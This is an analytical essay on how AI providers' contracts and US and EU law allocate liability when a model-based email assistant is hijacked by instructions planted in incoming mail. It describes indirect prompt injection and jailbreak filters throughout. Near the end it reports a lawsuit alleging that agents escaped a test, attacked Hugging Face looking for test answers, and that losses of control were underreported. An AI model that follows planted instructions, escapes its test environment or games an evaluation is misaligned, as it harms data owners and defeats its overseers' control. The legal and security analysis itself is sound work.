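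The April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires developers using the Azure OpenAI Service to write a system prompt that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement. They must also test their product for copied material and keep the results. If the product generates open-ended text, they must run a filter for known protected text and a jailbreak filter called Prompt Shield, both in blocking mode. Products that generate code also need the jailbreak filter.

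A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to ignore its restrictions. It can make the model recite text it would otherwise withhold, which is presumably why a copyright promise depends on stopping jailbreaks. The requirement took effect on 1 December 2023, sixteen days after *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced jailbreak detection as a preview feature.

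Microsoft's list requires only the filter for direct attacks, but the email assistant needs the one for indirect attacks. EDRM, an organisation for legal-technology professionals, explains that Prompt Shields address both kinds, and that Microsoft used to call direct attacks jailbreak risk. An integrator could satisfy the list without turning on the indirect shield, but would then have little protection against a poisoned email.

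Even so, the condition is an example of an indemnity tied to a security control. A customer that wants Microsoft to defend it must show that it complied, and it usually has six months to adopt a new safeguard. A customer that left the jailbreak filter off loses its cover even if the copying had nothing to do with a jailbreak. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that since August the fifth condition has applied in the same words to every covered product with configurable controls, including those left on their default settings.

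### The search for a security indemnity

The following documents contain no promise to indemnify customers for prompt injection or an agent's misbehaviour:

- OpenAI's service terms of November 2026
- Anthropic's commercial terms
- Google Cloud's service-specific terms and its list of indemnified services
- Microsoft's terms for online services, in the May 2026 edition, and its list of required mitigations
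- the generative AI clauses of AWS's service terms

A large customer may have negotiated such a promise privately.

Where these documents mention agents, they tend to shift responsibility to the customer. Microsoft (2026), for instance, makes the customer "solely responsible" for any agent the customer creates. ConductAtlas recorded that AWS added its DevOps Agent and Security Agent to its indemnified services in August 2026, but only for intellectual property claims about their output. AWS would therefore defend a customer if the Security Agent's report copied someone's text, but it has not promised to do so if an attacker takes control of the agent.

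The closest promise to security cover comes from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. In one contract, it agrees to defend its customer against third-party claims connected with an alleged "Security Incident", "except to the extent caused by an act or omission of Customer" or its users. That wording would suit a break-in at CoreWeave's data centre. A model provider that used it could resist a claim over the email assistant by arguing that the integrator helped cause the loss by connecting the assistant to its customers' files.

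Google has covered one kind of security loss. Attackers who break into a cloud account often use it to mine cryptocurrency and leave the customer with the bill. When Google launched its Cryptomining Protection Program in 2023, it offered eligible customers of a paid security product up to $1 million in credits if the product failed to detect such an attack. Google Cloud can change or end the programme on 30 days' notice. This loss is unusually easy for Google to cover because Google issued the bill, and forgiving it costs Google less than the amount billed.

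### Why copyright and not security

Control only partly explains why providers treat copyright and security losses differently. A provider chooses its training data, while the integrator decides which files and tools a hijacked model can reach. But users also have some control over copying, since they can paste in someone else's article and ask for a new version. Providers addressed this by excluding infringing inputs from their indemnities and requiring filters, and they could treat prompt injection in a similar way.

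Customers' control over their products better explains the size of the loss, because the damage depends on what each product can reach. A provider that offered every customer the same security indemnity would be insuring products it knew little about.

Copyright losses are easier for a provider to estimate than security losses, because US law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total can still be very large when there are many works. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies of their books. But that case concerned Anthropic's own conduct, so the company would have faced the claim even if it had never indemnified a customer.

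Providers will also withdraw intellectual property cover when it becomes expensive. The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers* reports that in February 2026 AWS stopped covering patent claims over codecs, the methods that compress audio and video, in six media services. AWS had failed to agree licence fees with some patent owners. Its terms for the Chime video-calling software contain a similar exclusion. Providers seem to decide what to cover more by the expected cost of claims than by whether the claims concern intellectual property.

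Copyright and security risks can both cause correlated losses, meaning losses that affect many customers at once. A new injection technique could work against thousands of products that share a model, and a ruling that the model's training was unlawful would affect all of those products too. The main difference is speed. A copyright case takes years, during which a provider can buy licences or add filters, whereas attackers can use a new injection technique the day they find it.

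A leak also creates far more claimants than a copied article, which may have a single owner. Whom the claimants sue probably matters more. Copyright owners have mostly sued the companies that trained the models, so a provider that promises to defend its customers takes on few additional cases. After a leak, people usually sue the company they trusted with their records. A security indemnity would therefore make the provider responsible for many claims that now reach only the integrator.

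The copyright promise therefore benefits providers, because it removed a fear that was holding back sales and added little to their own legal exposure. Smith's argument about paying customers applies equally to prompt injection, but covering those losses would cost providers more. They might still do it if enough buyers refused to connect a model to their email without that cover.

### A conditional security indemnity

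Microsoft's copyright terms suggest how a provider could cover injection without insuring every careless product. The terms and figures in this example are invented.

If a model follows instructions planted in outside text and third parties sue the integrator, the provider promises to defend the integrator and pay 80% of any award, up to ten times the integrator's annual fees. To qualify, the integrator must run the provider's indirect-injection filter in blocking mode, restrict the assistant to an approved list of tools, require a person's approval before the assistant sends files to a new recipient, and keep logs of what the model read and did.

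Suppose the integrator in the email case had met these conditions and the attack had succeeded anyway, perhaps because an employee approved the message without reading it. The provider's share of the $1.6 million in claims would be $1.28 million, which the limit reduces to $1.2 million. The integrator would pay the other $400,000 plus its own $400,000 in response costs, for a total of $800,000 instead of $2 million. This split would give the provider a strong reason to make its model and filter more resistant to attacks, while still leaving the integrator a strong reason to limit what the assistant can reach.

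Whether a provider could afford this depends on how often attacks succeed. If one customer in a thousand suffered such a loss each year, the expected cost would be $1,200 per customer, or 1% of fees. If one in fifty did, the cost would be $24,000, or 20%. A single attack technique that hit 500 similar customers at once would cost $600 million. The provider could cap its total payments for any one technique at, say, $50 million, but each of those customers would then receive only $100,000. An insurer could take on some of that risk for a premium.

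The arrangement would work only if both sides could check the facts. The provider hosts the filter, so its records show whether the filter was on. The approvals and tool restrictions run in the integrator's software, so the provider would have to rely on the integrator's logs. AWS already requires customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify for its copyright indemnity. Logs for an injection claim would need to include more, such as the text the model read before it acted. Otherwise the two companies could argue over whether the cause was an injection, an ordinary mistake by the model or a stolen password.

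They would also have to agree on who runs the defence. Under Anthropic's copyright indemnity, Anthropic chooses the lawyers and the strategy, and the integrator can reject a settlement only on limited grounds. An integrator can tolerate that when the opponent is a copyright owner it has no relationship with, but after a leak the opponents include its own end customers, and it might prefer a generous settlement to winning in court and losing their business.

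Either side could abuse the promise. Integrators with the riskiest products would be the most eager to buy it, and some might connect more data once they were covered. A dishonest integrator could plant a prompt injection itself and arrange for a friendly end customer to sue, although having to pay 20% of every award would make that less attractive.

The provider could abuse the conditions by requiring so many safeguards that almost no product complied, then advertising a security indemnity it rarely had to honour. To prevent this, the contract could let the provider refuse to pay only when the missing safeguard would have prevented the loss, much as AWS withdraws copyright cover from a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning caused the infringement. The provider could also add safeguards faster than customers could install them, but Microsoft's six-month notice period would help with that.

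## Rules on acceptable use, agents and preview features

Besides dividing losses, a model API contract sets rules for the integrator's conduct. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, and other clauses cover accounts, agents, documentation and testing. An integrator whose email assistant is hijacked probably hasn't broken these rules merely because the attack succeeded. But the provider can use them to suspend the integrator, sometimes immediately, and the integrator is responsible under them for most of what its agent does. If the attack came through a preview feature, the most the integrator could recover from Anthropic for its own losses falls from $120,000 to $1,000.

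### Responsibility for the account

Anthropic makes the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". Google Cloud's terms of service (October 2025) make the customer responsible for any use of its account and for the security of its passwords and API keys. These clauses most obviously apply when a key is stolen. If the thief runs up $30,000 in charges, the integrator has to pay them. The wording also fits prompt injection, because every request from a hijacked assistant carries the integrator's valid key.

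"Responsible" is a vague word. It clearly covers the bill for activity on the integrator's account, and it may let the provider treat that activity as the integrator's own conduct. It is less likely to oblige the integrator to compensate other people for losses the activity causes. Both contracts deal with third-party claims in detailed indemnities, so an arbitrator would have little reason to read another indemnity into a clause about accounts.

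### Whether a hijacked agent breaks the acceptable-use policy

Google Cloud's acceptable use policy forbids customers to use its services to violate other people's legal rights, or for unlawful, invasive or fraudulent purposes such as phishing. Customers also must not "allow" third parties to do so. The policy incorporates Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bars content that facilitates illegal activity. An assistant that sends 20,000 people's records to a criminal has clearly done something the policy is meant to prevent.

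The integrator would argue that its purpose was to answer mail, that the unlawful purpose was the attacker's, and that it never allowed the attacker to do anything. Google could reply that the integrator knew about prompt injection, still let the assistant send files to strangers, and is responsible for any use of its account.

Another clause in Google Cloud's October 2025 terms helps the integrator. A customer must "ensure" that its own use and its end users' use comply with the agreement, but need only make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised use. That lower standard would rarely matter if every successful hijacking breached the policy, so the better reading is that the integrator is in breach only if its precautions were unreasonable, which makes the assistant's permissions the main issue.

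Anthropic's rules bind the integrator and its "Users", meaning the integrator's customers and end users. An outsider who sends a message to a User is not a User, but Anthropic could still treat API requests from the integrator's assistant as the integrator's own use. Anthropic's Usage Policy, as revised in September 2025, applied the same prohibitions to agents as to all other uses and had no special rule for an agent under an outsider's control.

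A breach of the policy matters more under Anthropic's indemnity than under Google's or OpenAI's. Google's and OpenAI's already cover claims over the integrator's application, whether or not it broke the policy. Anthropic's is narrower, and a breach could extend it to claims unrelated to Inputs.

Google's October 2025 terms contain one exclusion that an integrator might use to contest its duty to indemnify Google. Neither side owes an indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from combining its own technology with materials it did not provide, unless the agreement requires the combination. Technology companies usually write such exclusions to protect themselves, but this one also protects the customer. The integrator could argue that the leak arose from combining its assistant with Google's model, which the agreement permits but does not require. Google would object that this reading would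 cancel the customer's indemnity for nearly every product built on its cloud, and an arbitrator would probably agree.

### Suspension and termination

Losing access to the model is a more immediate danger than a lawsuit. Under the October 2025 terms, Google may suspend the service if a customer doesn't correct an acceptable-use violation within 24 hours of being asked. An integrator could probably remove the assistant's ability to send mail in that time, but could not make the model resistant to prompt injection.

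The 24 hours are not guaranteed, because Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects unauthorised third-party access or if the customer has broken one of the agreement's listed restrictions. One of these prohibits violating the acceptable-use policy, so Google could treat the same violation as grounds for immediate suspension.

The integrator must also promptly tell Google about any unauthorised use it discovers. If a planted email counts as unauthorised use, reporting it could give Google the suspicion it needs to justify the suspension. An integrator that depends on one provider therefore has some reason not to report, even though staying silent would break the contract and leave other customers exposed to the same attack.

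In September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change to Google's termination clause. Google can now end the agreement immediately, without giving the customer the usual 30 days to fix a material breach, if it reasonably determines that the breach cannot be cured. Customers did not get the same right against Google. If an integrator carelessly leaked 20,000 records, Google could call the breach incurable because the records cannot be taken back. The integrator would answer that the breach was the missing safeguard, which it has since added.

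Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is violating the Usage Policy. It must give the customer 30 days to fix a material breach before terminating the contract for it, but it can also terminate without a reason on 30 days' notice.

Suspension can be fair to the integrator. When a provider sees an assistant sending out private files and stops it, the integrator and its users benefit too. But the threat of suspension falls almost entirely on the integrator, since the provider loses only one customer's fees.

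### What the agent clauses add

OpenAI's service terms have a section on "dots" and "related agentic features". Dots can act, share content and make purchases for a user. OpenAI makes customers responsible for the actions these features take and the content they share "on your behalf". Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task, including setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. If the agent spends money, customers must monitor their accounts and take errors up with the bank or payment company.

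A customer could argue that the first rule does not cover a hijacking, because an agent that sends files to a criminal is not acting on its user's behalf. The duty of oversight is harder to avoid. OpenAI could say that an assistant with access to thousands of records needed a person to check its outgoing mail, and the security agencies' warnings would support that argument. The section fits OpenAI's own agent features better than an agent the integrator built itself using the API, so it may not apply to the latter.

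Google Cloud's service-specific terms, as they applied in July 2026, make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions. This wording is less open to dispute because it does not require that the agent was acting for the customer at the time. The customer alone is also responsible for deciding whether the agent suits the job, authorising its access to data and systems, and supervising it in production.

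The definition of an agent may be narrower than that list suggests. Google defines AI Agents as systems that perform tasks for a customer and that the customer creates, orchestrates or starts "within an Agentic AI Service". An assistant built in Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for workplace agents, clearly qualifies. An assistant that runs on the integrator's servers and only sends text to a Google model might not qualify, although Google also counts "other agentic" features of its cloud as Agentic AI Services.

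Google has added such clauses to several of its contracts. Google Cloud added terms for agentic services to its Workspace office software on 3 December 2025. The 12 October 2026 revision of the main agreement, which widened the customer's indemnity to cover agents, also extended the restrictions on use to them, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. A model generated that summary, but Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy confirms part of it. On 15 October, the policy expressly applied to customers' use of agents.

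The October change probably closed a gap. The older indemnity covered a customer's "use of the Services" in breach of the rules. If an agent caused damage elsewhere, for instance by deleting files in another company's storage system, the customer could have argued that this was not a use of Google's services. Naming agents separately makes that argument much weaker. The change matters less for the email assistant, because the indemnity already covered claims arising from the integrator's application.

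Anthropic's commercial terms have no separate agent clause, so an integrator has to work out its rights and obligations from the general rules on accounts, Inputs and Outputs. Those rules address many of the same issues, but less explicitly.

### When documentation becomes a duty

OpenAI requires customers to use its APIs only "in accordance with the applicable documentation", and to ensure that their end users do the same. Providers' documentation contains security advice as well as instructions for making the software work.

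In late 2025, OpenAI's guide to building agents safely told developers to keep untrusted text out of the messages that carry the developer's instructions. It also recommended passing data between steps in fixed formats and leaving approval requests on when an agent uses tools. Anthropic gave similar advice for computer use, a tool that lets a model operate a computer by reading the screen and moving the cursor. It told developers to run the tool on an isolated machine with few privileges, restrict it to approved websites, and have a person confirm consequential actions.

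Suppose the integrator had turned off approval requests because its customers found them annoying, and the attack then succeeded. OpenAI could argue that the integrator had not used the API in accordance with the documentation. The integrator would reply that developers can choose which of a guide's recommendations to follow, and that "applicable" documentation means the reference pages for the features it used. The outcome could depend on the guide's wording, because "Never place untrusted text in a developer message" reads like a condition of use and "consider adding a filter" does not.

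If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the integrator could lose OpenAI's only performance warranty, which applies only if the integrator follows the agreement. It could also owe OpenAI damages, in most cases up to the ordinary cap. Even if the advice is not a contractual duty, claimants could cite it as evidence that the integrator was careless.

OpenAI writes the documentation and can revise it without renegotiating the contract. Each new warning about injection can therefore add to the integrator's duties and narrow OpenAI's warranty. A provider could abuse this by advising against every risky use, including the uses it advertises. But careful integrators need candid warnings, and a rule that punished providers for publishing them would make everyone less safe.

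Google Cloud makes the customer solely responsible for "disregarding safety instructions or Documentation", and for any safety filter the customer turns off, changes or never uses. Ignoring the documentation is not itself a breach under that clause. Anthropic's commercial terms do not require customers to follow its documentation.

### Preview features

Providers often release agent features as previews. Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model as a preview a year later. Google Cloud also added preview terms for Co-Scientist, a research agent, in October 2025. Providers remove these labels as products mature, so an integrator has to check and record the status of each feature it uses.

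The preview label can remove most of the protection in the standard terms. The amounts below assume that the integrator pays $120,000 a year, has suffered the $2 million loss, and can prove a breach.

| Provider | Warranty or indemnity for previews | Most the integrator could normally recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | $1,000 | 0.05% |
| Google Cloud | None | $25,000 | 1.25% |
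| OpenAI | None | $120,000, under the ordinary cap | 6% |

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the liability limit at the lesser of $1,000 and the previous twelve months' fees. Google Cloud uses the lesser of $25,000 and the agreement's ordinary cap, with exceptions for fraud, personal injury caused by negligence, infringement of the other party's intellectual property, and liability that a company cannot legally limit.

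OpenAI does not set a separate limit for previews, so its larger figure applies, but an integrator would have difficulty finding a breach to base a claim on. OpenAI disclaims every warranty for beta services, including any that the customer's content will be "secure". Because the service terms take precedence, OpenAI could argue that this disclaimer also overrides its promise to follow its Security Measures. The integrator would then have to rely on confidentiality or another obligation that the beta clause does not mention.

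Google's preview terms create another problem for the email assistant. Unless Google states otherwise, its data processing addendum does not apply to previews, and customers "should not" use them to process personal data. An assistant that reads customers' mail will almost inevitably process such data. If it relied on a preview feature, the integrator would lose the addendum's promises and go against Google's advice.

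Few products consist only of preview features. The assistant might run on a finished model and use a preview tool to read web pages. Google preserves its "unrelated commitments" for the finished service, but a prompt injection that enters through the tool and takes control of the model involves both the preview and finished services. Anthropic limits its liability "related to Beta Services", which seems broad enough to cover the whole incident. To preserve its claim, an integrator would need logs showing that the attack did not depend on the preview tool.

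Anthropic's beta clause limits Anthropic's liability and removes its indemnities to the integrator, but the integrator must still indemnify Anthropic. If third parties sued Anthropic for $1.6 million over Inputs that passed through a beta tool, the integrator could owe the full amount, while Anthropic's liability to the integrator would still be capped at $1,000.

There are sensible reasons for these limits. Providers learn from early users, and a provider facing full liability might keep a useful feature private for another year. An integrator can also refuse to put a preview into a product it sells. But agent features tend to be labeled as previews while they are newest, when their makers know least about how attackers will abuse them. The provider therefore has the least liability under the contract when more testing would probably help most.

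### Tools and connectors from other companies

An email assistant needs a connector to reach the mailbox, and the connector's supplier may have no relationship with the model's provider. Anthropic disclaims third-party features, stating that they "are not Services", so its promises about its Services don't cover them. When a company buys through a cloud reseller, Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for the reseller's platform.

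Google Cloud disclaims all liability for customers' access to and use of "Third Party Services" in connection with its agent services. The definition includes other companies' websites, software libraries and APIs. On a literal reading, a poisoned web page is a third-party service, and Google has disclaimed liability for an agent's visit to it. Google still keeps its obligations for the agent service itself, including those in the data processing addendum. An integrator could argue that the way Google's agent handled the page caused its loss, but it would still have to identify a promise that Google broke.

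OpenAI's equivalent covers apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI tells customers not to enable an app unless they "know and trust" the underlying application and have reviewed its terms. This advice helps against a malicious app but does little against indirect injection, because even an email service that a company has good reason to trust will deliver messages from strangers.

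By enabling an app in ChatGPT, a customer authorises and instructs OpenAI to send the app "applicable portions" of the customer's content. Suppose an attacker plants a message that makes ChatGPT pass confidential files to an outside app. OpenAI could say that the customer had authorised the transfer, which would weaken a claim for breach of confidentiality. The customer would answer that files selected by an attacker were not "applicable". The clause concerns ChatGPT, so it would not decide the same dispute over an assistant built on the API.

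These disclaimers leave the integrator to pursue the tool's supplier under a separate contract. If a connector costs $5,000 a year and its supplier also caps liability at twelve months' fees, the integrator would recover only 0.25% of the $2 million on a successful claim. Many connectors are free, open-source software, whose licences usually disclaim liability altogether.

### Whether the rules discourage testing

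An integrator has to attack its own assistant to find out whether it resists prompt injection. Google Cloud forbids customers to test its services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities", or to evade their filters, unless the agreement expressly permits it. An integrator that sends emails containing planted instructions to an assistant built on Google's model is testing its own product, but it does so by looking for a limitation in the model.

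The agreement may include the necessary permission. Google Cloud allows customers to run benchmark tests of its services, and a test that counts how many planted instructions the model follows is arguably a benchmark. But the conditions are awkward for security work. The customer must run the tests itself, which seems to exclude a hired security firm. It may also publish results only with everything needed to replicate them, which for an injection test would mean publishing working attacks.

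Google also makes the customer solely responsible for deciding whether an agent is fit for its use. A customer can hardly do that without testing the agent against a well-known attack, so an arbitrator would probably read the ban narrowly. A narrow reading may do little to help an integrator whose account Google has already suspended.

Abuse-detection software can flag legitimate tests as abuse. For some of its models, Google Cloud may log the prompts of customers on its standard terms to detect policy violations, while customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. For models it designates as Frontier Models, it may log both prompts and responses. Smaller integrators are more likely to be on standard terms, so they may run a greater risk of a false alarm.

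Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit reverse engineering but have no general ban on looking for vulnerabilities. Its Usage Policy of September 2025 prohibited deliberately bypassing safeguards to obtain harmful output without Anthropic's authorisation, and gave prompt injection as an example. That rule probably wouldn't cover a test that gets an assistant to send a dummy file to a dummy address, because the test produces nothing harmful, but it might cover one that tries to extract dangerous instructions from the model.

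There is little direct evidence that such bans reduce testing. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal safe harbour, because they feared they could lose their accounts or be sued for good-faith testing. The letter is evidence of this fear, but it doesn't measure how much research the fear prevented. Outside researchers also have less protection than integrators, who can negotiate permission before they sign a contract. Bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, also authorise some testing within limits that the provider sets.

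## Whether courts and statutes let these clauses stand

California law governs most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, and under it the liability cap would probably hold against the integrator with the email assistant. Two businesses may limit what they owe each other for breach of contract or ordinary negligence, but not for fraud or deliberate harm, and generally not for gross negligence. A provider whose model follows instructions planted in an email has rarely done any of these. The 20,000 people whose records leaked never agreed to the cap, so it would not limit any claim they had against the provider. From 9 December 2026, European law gives people harmed by defective software a stronger claim, but that claim does not cover most of the losses a leak causes.

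### When a cap holds between two businesses

Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract cannot exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for violating the law. In April 2025, the state's Supreme Court decided whether that rule also covers a clause that only limits damages, in its unanimous opinion in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (Liu, 2025).

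New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. It alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly. The contract excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at 24 months' revenue from the products, so a federal court dismissed the $6 million claim. The California Supreme Court held that a clause limiting damages for wilful injury is as invalid as one excluding them entirely, since otherwise companies could negotiate a price for harming each other on purpose. It did not decide whether VanLaw had wilfully harmed New England Country Foods.

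The opinion also reviews how California treats less serious wrongs. Applied to a model API contract, the rules come out roughly as follows.

| What the integrator proves against the provider | Does the cap hold? |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract, even a deliberate one | Yes, unless the clause is unconscionable |
| Ordinary negligence | Usually, between businesses |
| Gross negligence | Probably not |
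| Violation of a statute | Probably not |
| Fraud or wilful injury | No |

The top row matters most because nearly all the integrator's claims under the standard terms are for breach of contract. Motive makes no difference to these claims, so if a provider had promised to run an injection detector and switched it off to save money, section 1668 would not by itself remove the cap.

A clause is unconscionable if a stronger party imposed it unfairly and its terms are unreasonably one-sided. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California appeal court rejected an unconscionability challenge to a clause that excluded liability for lost profits in a contract to test food-disinfection equipment. An integrator could argue that it had no chance to negotiate the terms it clicked through. The provider would answer that its customer is a business, that the price reflects the cap,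 and that its competitors' terms are much the same. The last point also helps the integrator, which has little real choice if every provider imposes the same cap.

When a clause excludes liability for ordinary negligence, courts consider whether the contract affects the public interest. The leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), concerned a hospital that made patients sign away their right to sue. The court considered, among other things, whether the service was a practical necessity and whether the customer could have paid more for protection against negligence. Standard API terms offer no such option, but a company buying access to a model is in a very different position from a patient who needs a hospital. In 2006 an appeal court applied the same test to an oil-drilling contract after a well blew out, and enforced the clause.

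Courts treat gross negligence differently. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that agreements removing even a minimal duty of care are generally unenforceable. That case concerned a full release, but Liu found that most authority treats limits on damages the same way. Anthropic's cap therefore probably would not protect it from a gross negligence claim, even though the cap has no exception for one.

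An integrator could also invoke the words "violation of law", which cover careless violations as well as deliberate ones. California requires companies that hold certain personal information to protect it with reasonable security. If a provider broke that law, the integrator could argue that the cap was void to that extent. It would have to show that the law applied to the provider's handling of the records and that reasonable security included stopping this attack, which is much the same argument it would have to win under the confidentiality clause.

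### Why a negligence claim usually fails

The integrator can use the rule on gross negligence only if it has a negligence claim, which California's economic loss rule would probably bar. A company cannot sue its contractual partner for negligence merely because the partner performed badly and cost it money. It has to show that the partner broke a duty independent of the contract and caused harm beyond the broken promise.

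The rule prevents negligence claims from overriding the terms the parties agreed to. If customers could sue for negligence whenever a supplier performed poorly, the supplier could never rely on the limits it had negotiated, and would have to charge every customer for the risk of the largest possible loss.

In the invented case, nobody was hurt and no equipment was damaged. The integrator lost its $400,000 because a service it had bought did not behave as it hoped, and a court would probably treat that as a contract matter. The integrator might argue that the leak damaged its property, namely the records, but most of them belonged to its end customers, who still have them.

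This obstacle matters less under OpenAI's contract, whose exception for gross negligence also covers breach of contract. Under Anthropic's, the integrator would have to rely on section 1668, which does not cover a claim solely for breach of contract. Unless the integrator could find a duty independent of the contract, the ordinary limits would still apply.

The most plausible independent duty is the duty not to commit fraud. Suppose a provider learned in March that criminals were using a flaw in its hosted search tool to steal customers' data, told customers in April that it knew of no such attacks, and signed the integrator's renewal in May. The integrator could argue that the lie induced it to renew, and no cap would apply. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies* (2024), the California Supreme Court confirmed that deliberate concealment during a contract can also support a separate claim, if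 the duty to disclose and the harm are independent of the contract. But the judges in the food-equipment case threw out a fraud claim that amounted to a complaint about broken promises. It is also hard to accuse a provider of hiding prompt injection if it publishes warnings about it.

### Claims by people who never signed

The 20,000 people would probably first bring claims against the companies they know, the integrator's end customers. California's privacy act lets people claim between $107 and $799 each, without proving a loss, when a business's poor security exposes certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as Social Security numbers. The act mostly covers larger businesses. If it applied to all 20,000 people, the claims would total between $2.1 million and $16 million, compared with the $1.6 million assumed so far. The end customers would then try to recover that money from the integrator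 under their contracts with it.

Suing the model's provider is harder. The claimants would have to show that the provider owed a duty of care to strangers whose records were held by its customers' customers, that a careful provider would have made a more resistant model or a better filter, and that this would have prevented the leak. After years of public warnings, the provider would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. But it would argue that nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant, and that the leak happened because someone else let the assistant read private files and send mail.

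The type of loss can also prevent recovery. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property or injured anyone who worked there. Victims of data leaks therefore emphasise distress, lost privacy and time spent dealing with the consequences. Judges have disagreed about whether these harms are enough to support a claim.

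English law would raise similar questions. Reed and colleagues observe that whether a company is legally responsible for a failed machine, or for a human agent, depends on what the company could foresee and what precautions it took. They cite a January 2026 draft statement on liability for AI harms from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes guidance on how English private law applies to new technology.

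*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases on responsibility for automated conduct, and they suggest how judges may divide blame between a company and its supplier. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong statements, so the company using the software paid. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim against the maker of AI screening software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. This was an early ruling in a discrimination case, but it shows that someone outside the contract can sometimes sue the supplier directly.

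A provider that is only slightly at fault could face a large bill. In California, when several defendants' negligence causes a loss, each can owe all of the claimant's economic damages, but only its own share of damages for harms such as distress. Suppose claimants won $1 million in economic damages and $600,000 for distress, and a jury put 10% of the fault on the provider. If the integrator had gone bankrupt, the provider could owe the whole $1 million plus $60,000.

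### Passing the bill back to the integrator

If the integrator is solvent, the provider can recover what it paid under the customer indemnity. An old California rule limits OpenAI's broad version of that clause. When an indemnity does not mention the protected company's own negligence, courts usually read it to exclude "active" negligence, meaning harm the company itself caused or failed to prevent despite a specific duty. The customer may still have to cover "passive" negligence, such as failing to notice a danger someone else created.

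It is unclear whether a provider's negligence in a prompt injection case would count as active or passive. The provider trained the model that followed the attacker's instructions, which sounds active. But the integrator created this danger by connecting the model to private files, and the provider merely failed to notice. If OpenAI paid the $1.6 million judgment and an arbitrator called its negligence active, the integrator might owe none of it. If the arbitrator called the negligence passive, or found that the words "related to" in OpenAI's terms were broad enough to show an intention to cover active negligence too, the integrator could owe the full amount.

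Legal costs are a separate problem because a promise to defend takes effect when a claim is made, before anyone establishes fault. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a window manufacturer had to contribute to a builder's legal costs even though a jury had found that the manufacturer was not negligent. An integrator could likewise owe some or all of OpenAI's $200,000 in defence costs even if it did nothing wrong.

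Integrators mostly have to arbitrate their disputes with providers, while victims of a leak can go to court. A public ruling on whether a careful provider should have stopped an injection attack is therefore more likely to come from a lawsuit by those victims.

### What the current lawsuits concern

In the best-known case about AI agents doing damage, *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 after OpenAI's own models escaped from a test in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. The case is not about prompt injection,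 since no outsider planted instructions for the agents to follow.

California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and created a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

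The case still bears on API contracts in two ways. The state is not OpenAI's customer, so no liability cap or arbitration clause restricts it. The state also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading. A provider that makes no security promises in its contract could face the same accusation if its marketing suggested its product was secure.

The penalties may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted each person who was misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost much more than the penalties.

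California also argues in its complaint that the attack was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Bonta's office as saying that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an exploitable environment. People suing over an injection attack would make a similar argument, since every provider knows that planted text can redirect its models. A ruling on what precautions a company must take against known dangers could help them, although testing a model privately differs from selling it with warnings.

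Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. Strict liability would make OpenAI pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it had been careful. If a court accepted that theory for a hosted chatbot, lawyers would soon try it on a hosted model that an integrator had built into another product.

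### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states implement it through national law. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A hosted model inside an email assistant seems to fit that description. If so, both the integrator and the provider count as manufacturers, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either when a defect in the model made the assistant defective. No court has applied the definitions to a model API yet, and a provider could argue that a general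 model is too remote from the finished product to be a component.

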